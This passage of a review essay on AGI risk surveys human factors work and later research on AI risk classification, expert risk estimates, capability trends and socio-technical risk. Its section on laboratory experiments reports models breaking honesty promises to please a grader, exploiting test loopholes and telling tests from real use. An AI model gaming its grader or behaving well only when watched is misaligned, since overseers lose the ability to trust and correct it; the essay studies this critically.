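Both conference papers conclude that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent to manage, and that poor performance matters less. Their agreement adds little support for this conclusion, because largely the same researchers analysed the same imaginary aircraft. The danger from superintelligence in particular follows from what they assumed an AGI could become. If they had imagined an AGI that stayed at the level of a competent pilot, they would probably have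 found no risks of that kind.

### What McLean and his colleagues believed in 2023

In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, McLean and nine other human factors researchers, who were members of the group or its collaborators, published separate answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI were, which human factors concepts mattered most, and how the discipline could help. They wrote independently and allowed only minor corrections afterwards. They broadly agreed that AGI could seriously threaten human health and wellbeing, and that its developers should use human factors methods. They disagreed about whether AGI was possible, which dangers mattered most and how much influence their discipline would have.

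McLean wrote that he had been sceptical about AGI until the new chatbots persuaded him that it might be possible, though still a long way off. He expected the main risks to come from giving an AGI conflicting goals. His example was an AGI that runs a road system and has to balance safety, efficiency, public relations, the environment and cost. Finding the best balance is mathematically hard, so the AGI might put one goal first and neglect or drop another. McLean suggested setting minimum and maximum priorities for each goal, or designing explicit rules for trading one against another.

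The broken-links analysis does not look for conflicting goals. MILTON could receive all its information on time and still have to choose between lower speed limits and shorter journeys. McLean and colleagues do discuss this problem in the road study, where they note that MILTON would constantly have to prioritise among its 37 sub-tasks, but the risk they describe comes from the number of tasks, not from a missing message. The count of 363 therefore leaves out much of what worried the lead author most.

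McLean also criticized his own discipline's methods. Most of them, he wrote, describe a system at one moment and take a long time to apply, while an AGI might learn and change quickly. Both criticisms apply to the road study, which needed several workshops and rounds of review to produce one static description of a self-improving system. He also doubted that methods based on hierarchies would suit future systems, or that existing ways of assessing teamwork would suit teams of people and machines. He wanted to combine human factors methods with computer simulations that analysts could run many times.

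Nancy Cooke, who studies teams of people and machines at Arizona State University, did not think AGI was possible, because people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and she did not think it was worth pursuing. She preferred narrow systems that do dull, dirty or dangerous work, or that complement human abilities. Her argument is stronger against building a copy of the human mind than against AGI as the review defines it, since a machine could reach human-level intelligence by quite different means.

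Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was more concerned about people who believed AGI had already arrived. She gave the example of Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car has driven itself successfully on an easy road. She expected that someone would eventually trust ChatGPT's medical advice because its earlier advice on a skin lotion had been good, and die after following it. This danger exists even without AGI, and human factors researchers can study it in experiments with real users, which they cannot do with MILTON.

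Chris Baber, the computer scientist among the review's authors, argued that the usual remedy, aligning an AGI with human values, wrongly assumes that people's values can be expressed as consistent quantities for a machine to maximise. In his view, people work out what they value in context, by negotiating and by living with the consequences of their actions, and an AGI should learn in a similar way. This is a good objection to giving an AGI one fixed formula for human welfare, but a weaker objection to alignment in general, because many researchers would call Baber's own proposal a form of alignment.

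Peter Hancock, who had helped make the original case for applying human factors to AGI, gave the most pessimistic answer about the discipline. He expected it to have little influence. He argued that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps their profits and drop it when it seems to threaten them, and that professional standards take too long to write to keep up with AI. Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo feared that the field was already behind and urged her colleagues to publish in computer science and engineering journals. The full reports on MILTON and the combat aircraft appeared in ergonomics journals, where AI developers were unlikely to see them.

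## How far the gaps named in the review have been filled

The review appeared early in a boom in research on AI risk. Others have since done much of the work that McLean and his colleagues found missing, though they have published most of it outside journals and have mostly studied AI systems that already exist.

### A larger and better-ordered literature

In 2024, Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for published classifications of AI risks. They gathered 17,288 records from Scopus, seven preprint databases, citation searches and expert suggestions, and kept 43 documents, including the 2021 review. That December, the team featured the review on its website as the eighth framework in the collection, called the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository has since grown to 74 documents and 1,725 risks.

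Slattery and colleagues classify risks in two ways. One scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Going by the subdomains' definitions, five of the review's six categories fit into three subdomains. Escape from control, unsafe goals and poor ethics fit best under AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. The race to build AGI fits "competitive dynamics", and inadequate management fits "governance failure". Existential risk has no subdomain, probably because it is a possible outcome of several hazards.

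On this reading, the review covers three of 24 subdomains, while the average framework in the repository covers eight. It omits fraud, discrimination and environmental harm, among others. Authors usually associate these three with narrow AI, but an AGI could also cause them.

Recording causes separately from harms removes the main confusion in the review's six categories. But it doesn't show which risks matter most, because neither Slattery and colleagues nor McLean's team recorded how likely or severe each risk is.

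All but five of the 74 documents appeared after 2020. Only 25 are peer-reviewed articles, and only four are explicitly about AGI. Thirteen concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 27 do not define the kind of AI they discuss. The repository includes only classification schemes, so it cannot be used to estimate how many journal articles on AGI now exist. It suggests that researchers have shifted their attention from hypothetical AI systems to existing ones.

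### What 272 experts estimated

Five of the repository's authors then led a study of which risks matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains in a three-round Delphi study, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

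For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%: those two, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to the review's main concern, fell from about 17% to 9%.

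This threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the one in most writing on AGI. A loss of $100 billion would meet it without threatening humanity's survival. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but later raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The percentages are best read as a rough order of priority.

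The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy. They rated national security among the most vulnerable, and healthcare scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. These were the two fields in which the review had noted a lack of work. But a hospital cannot use a score for healthcare as a whole to find out which of its handovers might fail. That still requires a detailed study of one system, like those the group made of its imagined road manager and combat aircraft.

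The Delphi study lists McLean and Salmon as authors. Its statement of contributions credits them, like everyone outside the core team of five, with investigation and with reviewing and editing the text. Many authors also served on the panel. Saeri and colleagues collected the ratings anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, so the paper does not show whether McLean or Salmon rated any risks, or how.

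In 2021 the group had wanted a Delphi study to settle terminology, but Saeri and colleagues took their definitions from the repository and did not ask the experts to agree on them. When asked who should address risks to "AI welfare", some experts thought of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people, and the researchers left those results out of their main figures.

### A term still in dispute

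The meaning of "AGI" is no more settled than it was in 2021. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the term as if they agreed on its meaning when they do not. OpenAI's 2018 definition, for example, requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could do that without being able to learn an unfamiliar task, an ability that other definitions require. The authors count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone.

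Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to add their own definition of AGI. They think people disagree about AGI largely because they disagree about what AI is for, and that researchers should discuss this conflict of values openly. This is a serious objection to the Delphi study that McLean and colleagues proposed. Experts might usefully agree on search terms so that future reviews miss fewer relevant papers, but a vote on what AGI is would hide a dispute about aims. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue specific goals instead of AGI, which is close to the demand by McLean's group that analysts specify what an AGI would do.

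### Experiments on real models

The 16 articles in the review included no tests of AI systems. Researchers now run many such tests, but they publish much of this work in preprints and institutional reports, which the review's selection rules excluded.

The broadest summary is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They had guidance from over 100 experts and considered evidence published before December 2025. They define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

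Bengio and colleagues call the evidence uneven: it is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. The review's finding that the literature is mostly argument is therefore out of date for AI risk in general, but still partly holds for loss of control.

One laboratory study comes close to testing what the review called unsafe goals. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish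 between these cases.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding task, which the copies could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised a test.

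Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

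These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not show how the released model behaves. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. Newer models may be harder to examine, since GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. The experiment still gives measured support to part of the SantaNet story. SantaNet could know what parents meant and still pursue its target, and the late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before breaking its promise.

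### The expected date of AGI

The review estimated that AI would pass human intelligence between 2040 and 2070. Recent measurements make 2040 look late for the start of that range. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

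The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every 131 days, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months.

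*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that a more serious problem is that real work is messier than a test. Naam compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was widening. METR's tests also found weaknesses in the models' judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

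Whether AGI is close depends partly on how it is defined, which is disputed. Current models meet the review's standard of human-level intelligence on much of the work whose results can be checked, but fall short on some work that needs judgement. People designing controls today can't safely assume that AGI won't arrive before 2040.

There is also now some evidence on recursive self-improvement, which the group could treat only as a hypothesis in 2020. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR discloses in its *Independent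 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the findings properly. A doubled pace of research is still far from a machine that redesigns itself in days, and it leaves developers some time to learn from failures, though that time will shrink if the acceleration continues.

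### The system around the model and the faults inside it

Salmon restated the human factors case in February 2025, in UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. One of the myths is that AI technologies create risk by themselves. Salmon argued that safety depends on how AI, people, organisations, procedures and other technologies interact, and that researchers had done little work on these interactions. He expected interactions between AI systems to matter more as agents, which act with greater autonomy, became common.

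The repository gives this claim some support. Only 7% of its frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and Slattery and colleagues observe that existing schemes rarely include theory about interactions between people and AI. But they excluded documents that discuss the sources of sociotechnical risk in general terms, so they probably undercounted work on these interactions.

Engineers have started on the problem for existing AI. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, looked through standards, textbooks and recent research for formulas that evaluate risk. None had an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. The traditional formula treats risk as a set of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences. They propose adding a factor for socio-technical alignment (STA):

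risk = STA × {scenario, likelihood, consequences}

STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher one increases it. The value would depend on the AI's transparency, its operators' competence and trust in it, and the strength of the organisation's training and safety culture.

Their example is a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. If the designers added a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data, the traditional formula would typically give a lower risk, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. But Flehmig and colleagues point out that the operators would also have to understand a more complex system, and might not know what to do when the monitor and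 the AI disagreed. Without new training and procedures, the extra safeguards could make an accident more likely.

The example is persuasive, but it does not show that the formula needs another factor. Poor training raises the risk here by making operators more likely to ignore a warning, and the formula already includes likelihoods. An analyst who estimated those likelihoods correctly and then applied STA would count the effect of poor training twice. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional formula can capture such influences indirectly, but they worry that analysts will then neglect them. They have not specified how to calculate STA and say their example is not a formal validation, so for now STA is more useful for reminding analysts to consider these influences than for calculating risk.

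Saeri and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misaligned goals need a remedy inside the model, however well people organise its surroundings. They think measures by the businesses and people who use a model would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harm. One safeguard in the model may also reduce several risks, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development.

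Højmark and colleagues' work provides another reason. A model that does whatever it believes its overseers reward will behave well while they are watching and fail when oversight is absent or flawed. Closer supervision could therefore hide the fault without fixing it. Ordinary retraining might not help either, if it only teaches the model what graders want in a particular setting.

These are good reasons not to rely on outside controls alone. The methods the group used on MILTON and the combat aircraft cannot reveal what a trained model has learned to pursue. But technical work cannot replace outside controls either. Saeri and colleagues also argue that safeguards in a model will not stop power from concentrating in a few companies, and that competing developers have reasons to neglect safety unless regulation or liability changes their incentives.

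The scheme that Salmon, Carden and Hancock proposed in 2019 could include both kinds of remedy. But its controls inside the AGI were little more than headings such as "common sense" and "morals". The o3 experiments suggest that putting those controls into practice would take a lot of work, because a developer would first have to find out which goal the model had learned.
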